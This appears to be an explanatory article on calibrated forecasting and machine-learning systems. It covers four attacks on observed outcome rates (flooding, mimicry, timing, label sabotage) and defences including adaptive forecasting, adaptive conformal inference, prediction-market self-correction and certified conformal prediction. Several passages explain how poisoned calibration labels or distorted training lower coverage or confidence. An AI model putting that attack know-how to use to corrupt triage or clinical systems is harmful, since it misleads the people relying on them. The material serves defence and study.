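# Flooding, Mimicry, Timing Attacks and Label Sabotage Against Calibrated Machine-Learning Systems

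## Calibration, observed rates and four ways to corrupt them

A forecasting system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of all the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% turn out true. Meteorologists have measured calibration for more than seventy years, and the idea now also applies to machine-learning systems that assign a probability to a medical reading, a suspected fraud or a report of abuse. These systems usually calibrate their probabilities by counting how often past cases with a similar score, or from the same source, proved true, and adjusting the probabilities to match.

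An attacker can make a false report seem credible, or keep a true one from being read, without touching the software, by interfering with the count of how many reports proved true. They can send masses of worthless reports (flooding), pose as a source with a good record (mimicry), choose when reports arrive (a timing attack) or falsify the record of what proved true (label sabotage).

### What a stated probability means

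When US forecasters announce a 30% chance of rain, they mean, according to the National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a particular point over a certain period. No single day can prove such a forecast wrong, but a long run of days can. Collect every day on which the forecaster said 30%, count the wet ones, and their share should lie near 30%. With Y = 1 for an event that happens and Y = 0 for one that does not, calibration requires

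P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p

for every value of p that the system uses. For a classifier, a program that picks one of several categories, Y = 1 means that it picked the right one.

Here p is the stated probability, the number that the system attaches to a case before anyone knows the outcome. Its counterpart in the data is the observed rate, k positive outcomes among n cases. The two will rarely agree exactly, since n is finite. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a 2011 study of rain probabilities, allow for this with the interval

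p ± 2.576 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which should contain the observed rate of a calibrated forecast 99% of the time if the cases are independent. Their data cover almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 US stations over two years. Most of the National Weather Service's warm-season probabilities fell outside the interval, and on average they were too low: the three-day forecasts averaged 0.158, while it rained 21.9% of the time.

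Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. The two findings conflict less than they seem, because the test becomes very strict as n grows. At p = 0.3 and n = 25,000, the interval extends less than one percentage point to either side.

It is also easy to make calibrated forecasts that are useless. Rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour periods that the National Weather Service forecast. This share of true cases in the whole stream is called the base rate. A forecaster who always said 22% would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Bickel and colleagues say such forecasts lack sharpness, meaning probabilities close to 0 or 1.

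### Measuring the gap

Take an invented forecaster who covers 100 days and uses only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Days (n) | Wet days (k) | Observed rate (k/n) | Stated minus observed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.170 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.250 |
| All days (mean 0.42) | 100 | 41 | 0.41 | +0.01 | 0.210 |

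Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11. Signed ECE keeps the sign of each gap and is only +0.01 here, because the numbers that were too low on fifty days nearly cancel those that were too high on thirty. It shows the direction of a general bias but can miss errors in opposite directions.

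Papers differ on the sign of the gap. In the table, the gap is the stated probability minus the observed rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 language models, uses the same convention. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative gap means overconfidence.

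The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Brier proposed it at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because older scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to announce something other than what they expected. With his score, forecasters do best on average by stating their real estimates. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the version in the table.) He also compared 85 forecasts with the weather that followed and found that it rained half the time when forecasters had said 80% or more.

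The Brier score and ECE measure different things. If the invented forecaster replaced 0.10 with 0.20 and 0.90 with 0.70, ECE would drop to zero and the Brier score would improve from 0.210 to 0.193. A colleague who said 0.41 every day would also have an ECE of zero, but a Brier score of 0.242. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst divides forecasts into bands. Published studies use five to fifteen bands, so their ECE figures are only roughly comparable.

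### Accurate and miscalibrated

If a probability of 0.50 or more counts as a forecast of rain, the hypothetical forecaster is right on 71 days out of 100. The corrected probabilities produce the same forecasts, so they are also right on 71 days. Accuracy depends on which side of 0.50 each probability falls, while calibration depends on the probabilities themselves, so either can change without the other.

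Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that a more accurate network can be less well calibrated. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, an older five-layer design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the penalty being minimised by raising the network's confidence. In one run, the classification error on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less accurate.

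Their preferred fix was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose that number to fit a held-out set of cases with known outcomes. A number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which category ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. On the ResNet, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later compared newer model families with and without it.

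Language models can also become more accurate but less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, the tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and ECE by 13.1%. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise describes neural networks' remaining miscalibration as mostly overconfidence.

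In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing among four answers with 25% confidence each time. Their better-known finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, has weaker support. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and its Brier score rounds to 0.103, the same as that of the supposedly best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its own accuracy on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal.

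In a more extreme case from research mathematics, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average stated probability was 0.617, but it settled only 9, or 10.3%. ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the selection, since a list of problems that a model rates highly will contain many that it overrates. The order of the scores was still informative, as the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had put at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

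### From a probability to an action

A good ranking is enough for someone who works down a list until the budget runs out. Most automated systems act at a threshold, which requires accurate probabilities. Suppose that investigating a report takes one hour and that catching a true one saves five. If p is the probability that a report is true, investigating it saves time on average when 5p > 1, so the threshold is 20%. If a system assigns a 30% probability to cases that are true 10% of the time, staff will investigate them and save only half an hour for every hour of work. The same reasoning applies to abstaining, where a system declines to answer below some level of confidence, and to escalating, where it passes the case to a person or a stronger model.

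Lee and colleagues measured the damage in federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model while each keeps its own data. They let some participants distort their part of the training so that the model's confidence shifted while its accuracy hardly changed. In one test, a heart-rhythm classifier passed every reading below 90% confidence to a clinician for checking. Making the model overconfident raised the number of wrong readings that went unchecked from 250 to 1,812, and making it underconfident raised the number of needless checks from 1,647 to 8,465. This was a simulation with ten participants and one public database, and a different threshold would give different counts. The direction of the harm is less uncertain, because only low-confidence readings go to a clinician.

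### The observed rate as k out of n

A system that recalibrates itself runs in a loop. When a signal arrives, such as a report or a transaction, the system scores it. The score leads to a decision to investigate, ignore or escalate. Later, a person or another program records how the case turned out. This recorded label may differ from the true outcome. The system then calculates new observed rates from the labels in a recent stretch of data, called the recalibration window, and applies those rates to later signals.

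Histogram binning, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues tested, is the simplest version of that last step. It sorts past cases into bands by score and replaces the stated probability of each band with that band's k/n. A system can also group cases by sender instead of score and use each sender's k/n. All the methods in their comparison assume that calibration cases and future cases follow the same distribution. An attacker who reacts to the system has a strong incentive to make that assumption false.

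The loop has weak points even when nobody attacks it. A case that no one investigates may never get a label, or may get "false" by default, so current decisions affect later rates. Both k and n also depend on judgements about what to count. Khaitan and colleagues began with 13 successes in 100 problems. They removed eight problems that someone had already settled before the model gave its probabilities, including two that the model itself had settled. They also removed five with faulty formulations, including two that the model had "solved" through conditions missing from the question. That left 9 successes in 87. These careful, good-faith exclusions lowered the observed rate from 13% to 10.3%, and the range of rates from all defensible choices may be wider.

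Each of the four attacks changes the fraction k/n in its own way.

- Flooding adds to n. Worthless signals enlarge the denominator and add little or nothing to k, so the rate falls. If reviewers cannot keep up, true signals also go unread, and k may fall as well.
- Mimicry moves cases into a trusted group. A forged signal receives the high stated probability that the group has earned, and the group's own rate suffers only later, once labels for the forgeries come in.
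- A timing attack selects which cases are in the window at the moment when the system uses the rate. Every label can be correct and every sender genuine, and the rate can still be wrong for the decision at hand.
- Label sabotage alters k. The cases stay as they were and the record of their outcomes changes, in whichever direction suits the attacker.

In computer security, "timing attack" normally means working out a secret, such as an encryption key, from how long a computation takes. That is a side-channel attack, which uses information leaked through a physical by-product of computing. Timing attacks on calibration instead exploit the order of events, by placing signals just before a decision or just after an update.

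All four also differ from attacks on the model or its inputs. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) make tiny changes to pictures that shift a classifier's confidence without changing its chosen category. Let q be the classifier's accuracy and K the number of categories. In the worst case they derive, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer has the lowest confidence a top choice can have, about 1/K. The average gap is then (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K. For a classifier that is 90% accurate over 100 categories, this is 0.991, close to the maximum of 1, and a monitor that tracks only accuracy would not detect the attack.

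If an attacker distorts a model's probabilities, an accurate count of outcomes would expose the attack, because the observed rates would differ from the stated probabilities. If the attacker corrupts the count instead, this comparison is much less useful. Recalibration, the usual fix for bad probabilities, can then even carry the error into the next round of decisions.

### A triage system with two kinds of sender

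We can compare the four attacks using a simple example with round numbers. A triage system receives 1,000 reports a week and decides which deserve attention. Some reports come from Source A, which has a good record, and the rest come from everyone else, whom we call Group B.

| Sender | Reports (n) | True reports (k) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Group B | 800 | 50 | 6.25% |
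| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

We first assume that the truth about every report eventually comes out and that someone records it correctly. The system could then assign a probability of 15% to every report, or 50% to A's and 6.25% to B's. Both policies are calibrated, but the second is sharper, with a Brier score of 0.097 against 0.128. At the 20% threshold from the earlier example, the system investigates nothing under the first policy. Under the second, it investigates A's 200 reports and finds 100 of the 150 true ones, but misses the 50 from B. Most of the system's usefulness comes from distinguishing A from B, which also gives an attacker a reason to imitate A.

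Weekly observed rates vary even without an attack. By the interval that Bickel and colleagues use, source A, whose reports are true half the time, will show an observed rate between 41% and 59% in a week of 200 reports. For B the range is about 4% to 8.5%. A four-week window would narrow A's range to roughly 45% to 55%, but it would keep older cases in the calculation for longer. These ranges assume that reports are independent of one another. That assumption fails as soon as one party sends many reports, so during an attack the ranges are a poor guide to which changes are suspicious.

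Researchers have proposed three broad ways to keep such rates usable when someone is trying to corrupt them. Adaptive forecasting keeps correcting its probabilities as outcomes arrive. Certified methods come with a proof of how much damage a limited amount of corrupted data can do. They include versions of conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Admission control restricts who may submit signals and how many.

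## The case for forecasters and markets that adapt

Adaptive forecasting is the least restrictive of the three approaches because it doesn't limit how much an attacker may send or who may submit. The forecaster only needs to learn how each case turned out and adjust the next probability. In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that such a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run even if an opponent chooses every outcome. That opponent is far more powerful than any a real system is likely to meet. An attacker in the triage example controls only whether their own reports are true or false.

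### An opponent who can predict the forecast

Suppose a rainmaker controls the weather and knows how the forecaster works. He keeps the day dry whenever the forecast will be 50% or more, and otherwise makes it rain. It then never rains on days with a 60% forecast and always rains on days with a 30% forecast. For a stated probability p, the gap between p and the observed rate of rain is p if p ≥ 0.5 and 1 − p if p < 0.5, so it is always at least 0.5. If each stated probability counts as its own band, ECE is also at least 0.5.

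A. P. Dawid gave this example in 1985. More data or a better model would not help, because the rainmaker only needs to work out the forecast in advance, and he can do that for any deterministic method, meaning one that always produces the same forecast from the same history. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) reached the same conclusion with a milder rainmaker, who leaves the weather to chance but sets the chance of rain to something other than the forecast. Dawid had shown earlier that a consistent Bayesian forecaster, who updates a prior belief as evidence comes in, fully expects to be calibrated. Oakes's example proves that no prior can make the forecaster calibrated for every possible sequence of weather.

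### How randomising helps

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature wins if the forecaster cannot randomise, as in Dawid's example, but a forecaster who can randomise can bring the stated probabilities and the observed rates as close together as he likes. This works even if the rainmaker knows the method and the whole history, because he has to choose the weather before he sees which forecast the random draw produces. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), the result was so unexpected that many journal editors rejected the paper without review because it "cannot be true".

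Hart's own proof is short. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices he makes. She can then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the midpoint of one of N equal bands. Her forecasts miss the observed rates only through rounding and luck. Over T days, the two together give

expected ECE ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T).

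With T = N³, both terms equal 1/(2N), so the expected error is at most 1/N.

In reality she does not know his strategy. But with a fixed number of days and a fixed list of possible forecasts, the two are playing a finite game, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If one player in such a game has a good reply to each of the other's strategies, that player also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. This inference is not valid in general, since, as Hart points out, every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children. It is valid here because the game is finite and the players may randomise.

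The formula also shows roughly how long the guarantee takes to become useful. Getting the expected error down to 10 percentage points takes 1,000 cases, or one week of reports in the triage example. Getting it down to 5 points takes 8,000 cases, or eight weeks, and 1 point takes a million, or about 19 years. These are worst-case figures, and a forecaster facing ordinary weather would usually do better.

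Hart's proof shows that a suitable strategy exists without constructing it. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives one simple enough to follow by hand. A rain forecaster divides the probabilities into ten bands and records how often it rained after forecasts in each. If the forecaster has never used a band, or its observed rate lies inside it, the forecaster predicts its midpoint. Otherwise, the rate in the bottom band must be too high and the rate in the top band too low, so the direction of the error has to switch somewhere in between. The forecaster finds two neighbouring bands where it rained too often in the lower one and too rarely in the upper one, and picks at random between them.

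Say that the forecaster announced 45% on 40 days, of which 24 were wet, and 55% on 60 days, of which 24 were also wet. The boundary between the bands is 50%. Measured against it, the lower band has 4 wet days too many and the upper band has 6 too few. Foster's rule is to announce 45% with probability 6/10 and 55% with probability 4/10. If it rains, a forecast of 45% adds half a day to the lower band's error, while a forecast of 55% takes half a day off the upper band's error. Multiplying each change by its probability and by the error it adds to or reduces gives

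0.6 × 4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.

If it stays dry, the signs reverse and the sum is again zero. The rainmaker gains only a small random drift from either choice. The expected sum of the squared errors grows by at most 1 per day, so the errors themselves grow no faster than the square root of the number of days, and their average per day shrinks towards zero. The only remaining error comes from the width of the bands, which the forecaster can make as narrow as she likes.

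This method requires no knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call it "backcasting" because it only makes today's error tend to offset earlier ones. Much of its appeal under attack is that it makes no assumptions about where the reports come from, so an attacker has none to violate.

Foster and Hart also explain that calibration lets people who act on forecasts keep the same decision rule when the forecasting method, or the world, changes. They describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than its miscalibrated sales model suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated neural network replaced that model, the retailer lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra. Similarly, a triage team can keep a 20% threshold if the probabilities stay calibrated while attackers change their tactics.

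### When the attacker sees the forecast first

The theorem depends on keeping the random draw secret until the outcome is fixed. In Foster's method, only the last digit of the forecast is secret, but a rainmaker who learns it can go back to Dawid's strategy. A public risk score or market price lacks this protection because everyone can see the whole number.

A forecaster can stay calibrated against Dawid's rainmaker if nearby forecasts are scored together. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49% and 50%. It rains after every 49% and stays dry after every 50%, so the gaps between forecast and observed rate are 0.51 and 0.50. Pooling the days gives an average forecast of 49.5% and an observed rate of 50%. Foster and Hart define continuous calibration, which blends neighbouring forecasts in this way, and prove that a deterministic method can guarantee it even if the opponent sees every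 forecast before choosing the outcome.

The weaker standard can still hurt someone who uses a sharp threshold. Suppose 80 reports have a stated probability of 20.1% and are all false, while another 20 have a stated probability of 19.9% and are all true. Across all 100, the stated probabilities average 20.06% and the observed rate is 20%, which is almost perfect. But a team that investigates everything above 20% would check all the false reports and none of the true ones. Foster and Hart recommend randomising near the threshold, where investigating a report is about as good as skipping it. If each investigation takes an hour and each true report found saves five, a team that investigated a random half of these reports would spend 50 hours, find about 10 true ones and break even, as a stated probability of 20% implies.

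### How fast the error can shrink

Theorists usually give the total calibration error over T rounds, which is T times ECE. Foster and Vohra's approach gives a total of order T^(2/3), ignoring constant factors. No one improved the exponent for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, then showed that a slightly smaller exponent is possible, without giving its value. Their argument used the minimax theorem, so it did not provide an efficient algorithm. Zhang (2026) supplied an efficient algorithm in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288.

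Other work gives lower bounds on the calibration error that any forecaster can guarantee. Fair coin flips are enough to force an error of order √T over T rounds. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues later raised it to T^0.54389. The table converts these exponents into an average error after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Result | Type | Total error | Average error at T = 1,000,000 |
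|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | Guarantee | T^0.6667 | 1.00% |
| Dai and Fishelson | Guarantee | T^0.6629 | 0.95% |
| Dagan and colleagues | Floor | T^0.5439 | 0.18% |

The recent progress matters mathematically but would hardly change a real system's performance. The gap between 0.95% and 0.18% has not been closed.

For the version that pools nearby forecasts, the smallest achievable error is known up to a constant factor. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, proved that a forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error, a close relative of Foster and Hart's measure, to order √T. Against fair coin flips, a forecaster can cancel most of that error with slightly biased forecasts, so coin flips do not show that √T is the best possible. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, found a rainmaker who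 prevents this by making rain more likely whenever it has already rained more than the forecasts implied. The forecaster must then either let the error build up or make badly biased forecasts to reduce it. Once the accumulated error reaches √T/3, the rainmaker repeats the same weather until the end so that the error cannot shrink. Every forecaster therefore has an expected total error of at least (9/155)√T.

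Ji and Gu also cite a deterministic forecaster from 2025. Over T cases, its forecasts would need to change by at most 2√T + 1 in total to be perfectly calibrated. That is an average of at most 6.4 percentage points per forecast over 1,000 cases, or 0.2 points over a million. Guarantees of this size are good enough for many practical purposes if the system sees enough cases.

### Adaptive conformal inference

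The same idea works for conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. The ordinary version assumes exchangeability, meaning that past and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. An attacker who reacts to the system breaks that assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the need for it by having the system correct itself after every case.

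Let α be the share of misses that the user will accept, for example 10%. The system keeps a working value α_t, and a lower α_t produces a larger set. Let err_t be 1 if the set at step t missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. The next working value is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a small positive step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value from 0.1000 to 0.0955, while a hit raises it from 0.1000 to 0.1005. It takes nine hits to undo one miss, which is what a 10% miss rate requires.

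The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, the working value has moved by γ × (αT − number of misses). It cannot move far, because a value below 0 makes the set include every possible answer, which rules out a miss, and a value above 1 makes the set empty, which guarantees one. The working value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

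In the example, starting from α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the miss rate over 10,000 cases must lie between about 8.2% and 11.8%. Over 1,000 cases the bound is 18 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use. A step size of 0.05 would reduce it to 1.9 points but make the sets change size much more from one case to the next. Unlike Foster and Vohra's theorem, this guarantee requires no secrecy. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an attacker who sees each set first.

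Such an attacker can still do a lot of damage. Suppose he makes the system miss whenever its set leaves any answer out. Starting from 0.1, the working value falls by 0.0045 per miss, so 23 misses in a row take it below zero. From then on, the system includes every answer in about nine cases out of ten and misses in the rest. It misses about 120 times in the first 1,000 cases, and in the long run its coverage is exactly 90%, as promised. But a set that contains every answer gives the user no information. This example shows how weak a guarantee of average coverage over the stream can be. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 overview, describes it as weaker than the guarantees available when the data are exchangeable or close to it.

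### Why manipulators might improve a market

A prediction market can correct itself before anyone knows the outcome. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. If a manipulator pushes the price of an event with a 30% chance from $0.30 to $0.40, anyone who knows the real chance can sell contracts for $0.40 that are worth $0.30 on average. Selling brings the price back down, and the manipulator loses money on average by having bought at the inflated price.

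*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to end up near a target that the other traders don't know. The others allow for the target they expect on average, so that expected target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it increases the profit from knowing the truth and so gives traders more reason to become informed. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson concludes that wealthy interests with a political agenda would be good for markets on climate change. He compares them to noise traders, whose bets are unrelated to what a contract is worth and who therefore lose money to people who know more.

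Laboratory experiments give this view some support. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues ran markets in which participants with private information traded simple assets while outsiders estimated the assets' values from the prices alone. The prices reflected only part of what the traders knew, but they significantly improved the outsiders' estimates. The experimenters then gave some traders a stake in the outsiders' estimates. Those traders tried to distort the prices, but the estimates did not become measurably less accurate.

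Earlier field evidence also suggested that markets recover from manipulation. In a 1998 experiment, Colin Camerer placed large racetrack bets and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition. But the evidence was limited, because a laboratory study can run only a handful of markets and the best-known field experiment on a real prediction market consisted of 15 bets in two related markets.

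### Pushing 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a platform whose prices were well calibrated. It had about 10,000 active users, who traded in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until each market's price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in the second until it had fallen by 5, and did nothing in the third. They then compared average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups.

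| Time after the bet | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Because Rasooly and Rozzi chose the markets at random, their bets almost certainly caused the gap. The 60-day estimate is less precise than the others, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 8 points, but is clearly above zero. The distortion in a single market is about half of each gap. A price pushed from 17% to 22% would on average still be near 21% a week later, wrongly above a 20% threshold.

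Their model suggests why prices recover only in part. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop betting before undoing the whole push. Some also change their minds because they take the new price as evidence. In a simulation with 11 traders who did not treat the price as evidence, the market undid about 40% of a 5-point push. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, it undid none. The field data fit this account. Markets with more traders than the median undid 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, undid 47%, compared with 23% for the others, though that difference is only weakly significant.

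The experiment only partly undermines Hanson and Oprea's argument. Their argument assumes that traders know a manipulator may be at work, whereas Manifold's users had no particular reason to suspect one. The sums were also too small to motivate much research. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the platform's currency (about $2) to move, and the winnings were for charity.

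A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars addresses the second objection only in part. The two economists moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster, but they stayed higher in the "yes" group than in the "no" group on every day measured. It is uncertain whether large markets would do better. Hanson expects more money to attract more informed traders, but Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a costly push could last longer because it is expensive to reverse and looks more like an informed bet. They also made only one bet per market, and a determined manipulator could keep betting.

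The self-correction argument is therefore right about the direction prices move, but too optimistic about how far and how fast they move in small markets. It is also less general than Foster and Vohra's theorem, which holds whatever the opponent does, because a market recovers only if enough informed people have an incentive to trade.

### Limits of the long-run guarantee

A calibrated forecaster may know nothing, like the one who says 22% every day. Foster and Hart (2023) argue in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is the better test of expertise, since anyone can get a good calibration score by hedging. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error (measured here with squared gaps) and a term for how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

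They also show that a forecaster can become calibrated without giving up expertise. The simplest method, histogram binning updated after every case, replaces each forecast with the rate of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this removes the calibration error and keeps the second term. It cannot add knowledge that the original forecasts lacked, so an attacker who makes true and false reports look alike can leave the system calibrated but useless.

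The guarantee also applies to an average over many cases. An expected error of 10 percentage points over 1,000 reports allows 100 false reports to each receive a probability near 100%, and they could all arrive on the same afternoon. An attacker who needs to succeed only once, for example by moving a price just before a decision, may not care that the forecaster recovers later.

Finally, all these methods assume that the forecaster learns the true outcome of every case. The triage team learns it only for the reports it investigates. If the team ignores everything below 20%, a source that has fallen to 15% may stay there permanently, because no new outcomes can raise its rate. Investigating a small random sample of low-scoring reports would supply those outcomes and take a modest amount of staff time. Falsified outcomes are harder to deal with, because an adaptive forecaster will match false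 records as reliably as true ones.

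## The case for certified limits on corrupted data

Certified methods assume that some of the recorded data are false. The defender chooses a corruption budget, the largest number or share of data points that an attacker could have altered, and proves guarantees about the system that hold under any attack within that budget.

Certified limits are attractive mainly because their proofs cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, point out that new attacks easily overcome defences without such a proof. Unlike an adaptive forecaster's guarantee, a certificate also applies from the first decision and doesn't require anyone to learn the true outcome afterwards.

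### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction suits such proofs because the calibration data affect its output through a single number, a threshold. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps, illustrated here with a classifier that sorts incoming reports into fraud, abuse and spam.

1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and set aside another part, the calibration set, for which the right answers are available.
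2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the right answer fits the classifier's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that answer. If it gave fraud 70% and the report was about fraud, the score is 0.30.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is again the accepted share of misses.
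4. For a new case, work out the score that each possible answer would have, and output every answer at or below the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% coverage, the rank is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, rounded up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. In this example, that score is 0.80. The classifier gives a new report a 70% probability of fraud, 25% of abuse and 5% of spam, so the labels' scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. Only the first two are below the threshold, so the output is {fraud, abuse}.

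The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α,

and its proof takes two sentences. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The chance that it falls among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or 90.0%.

This argument doesn't require a good classifier; a poor one gives the same coverage with larger sets. But the 90% is an average over all cases, and with simple scores like this one, the sets tend to cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely.

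### What 20 altered cases cost

Suppose an attacker alters 20 of the 1,000 calibration cases. He picks 20 with scores above the threshold and changes their labels so that their scores drop to the bottom of the list. Every score that was below them moves up 20 places, so the score now at rank 901 is the one that was at rank 881. Coverage falls to 881/1,001, or 88.0%. If that score is 0.74, the set for the report in the example no longer includes "abuse".

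A defender who plans for up to 20 altered cases can use the 921st score instead of the 901st. In the worst case, this is the 901st score in the original data, which restores the guarantee. An attacker may instead want prediction sets too large to use, and can produce them by moving 20 low scores to the top.

| Threshold | No attack | 20 high scores moved to the bottom | 20 low scores moved to the top |
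|---|---|---|---|
| 901st score | 90.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| 921st score | 92.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% |

Coverage in the second row never drops below 90%, but the sets are larger than necessary whenever the attack is weaker than the defender planned for. A budget of 99 cases forces the defender to use the highest score on the list, and at 100 no score is high enough, so the set must include every possible answer. The method can therefore tolerate corruption in just under a tenth of the calibration data, about the same share as the misses the user agreed to accept.

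### Experiments with poisoned calibration data

Accidental errors do much less damage than deliberate ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues credit Einbinder and colleagues with showing in 2022 that standard conformal prediction withstands random label errors. This is probably because a label chosen at random usually fits its case badly, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. An attacker instead chooses cases and labels that lower the threshold.

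Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, using only 100 to 150 pictures for calibration. With clean labels, standard conformal prediction covered the right answer 89.7% of the time. One maliciously changed label reduced that to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. The direction agrees with the theory, but the exact figures warrant some caution because the drops are roughly two to four times what the ranking argument predicts for calibration sets of that size (one place in 100 is about one percentage point).

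Their defence searches for the most cautious threshold that any calibration set within k label changes of the observed one could produce. The clean calibration set is one of these, so the threshold is at least as cautious as the clean one. The defence kept coverage at 90.0% with one changed label and 90.1% with two. On clean data, the average prediction set grew from 1.41 answers to 1.58 when guarding against one change and 1.62 when guarding against two.

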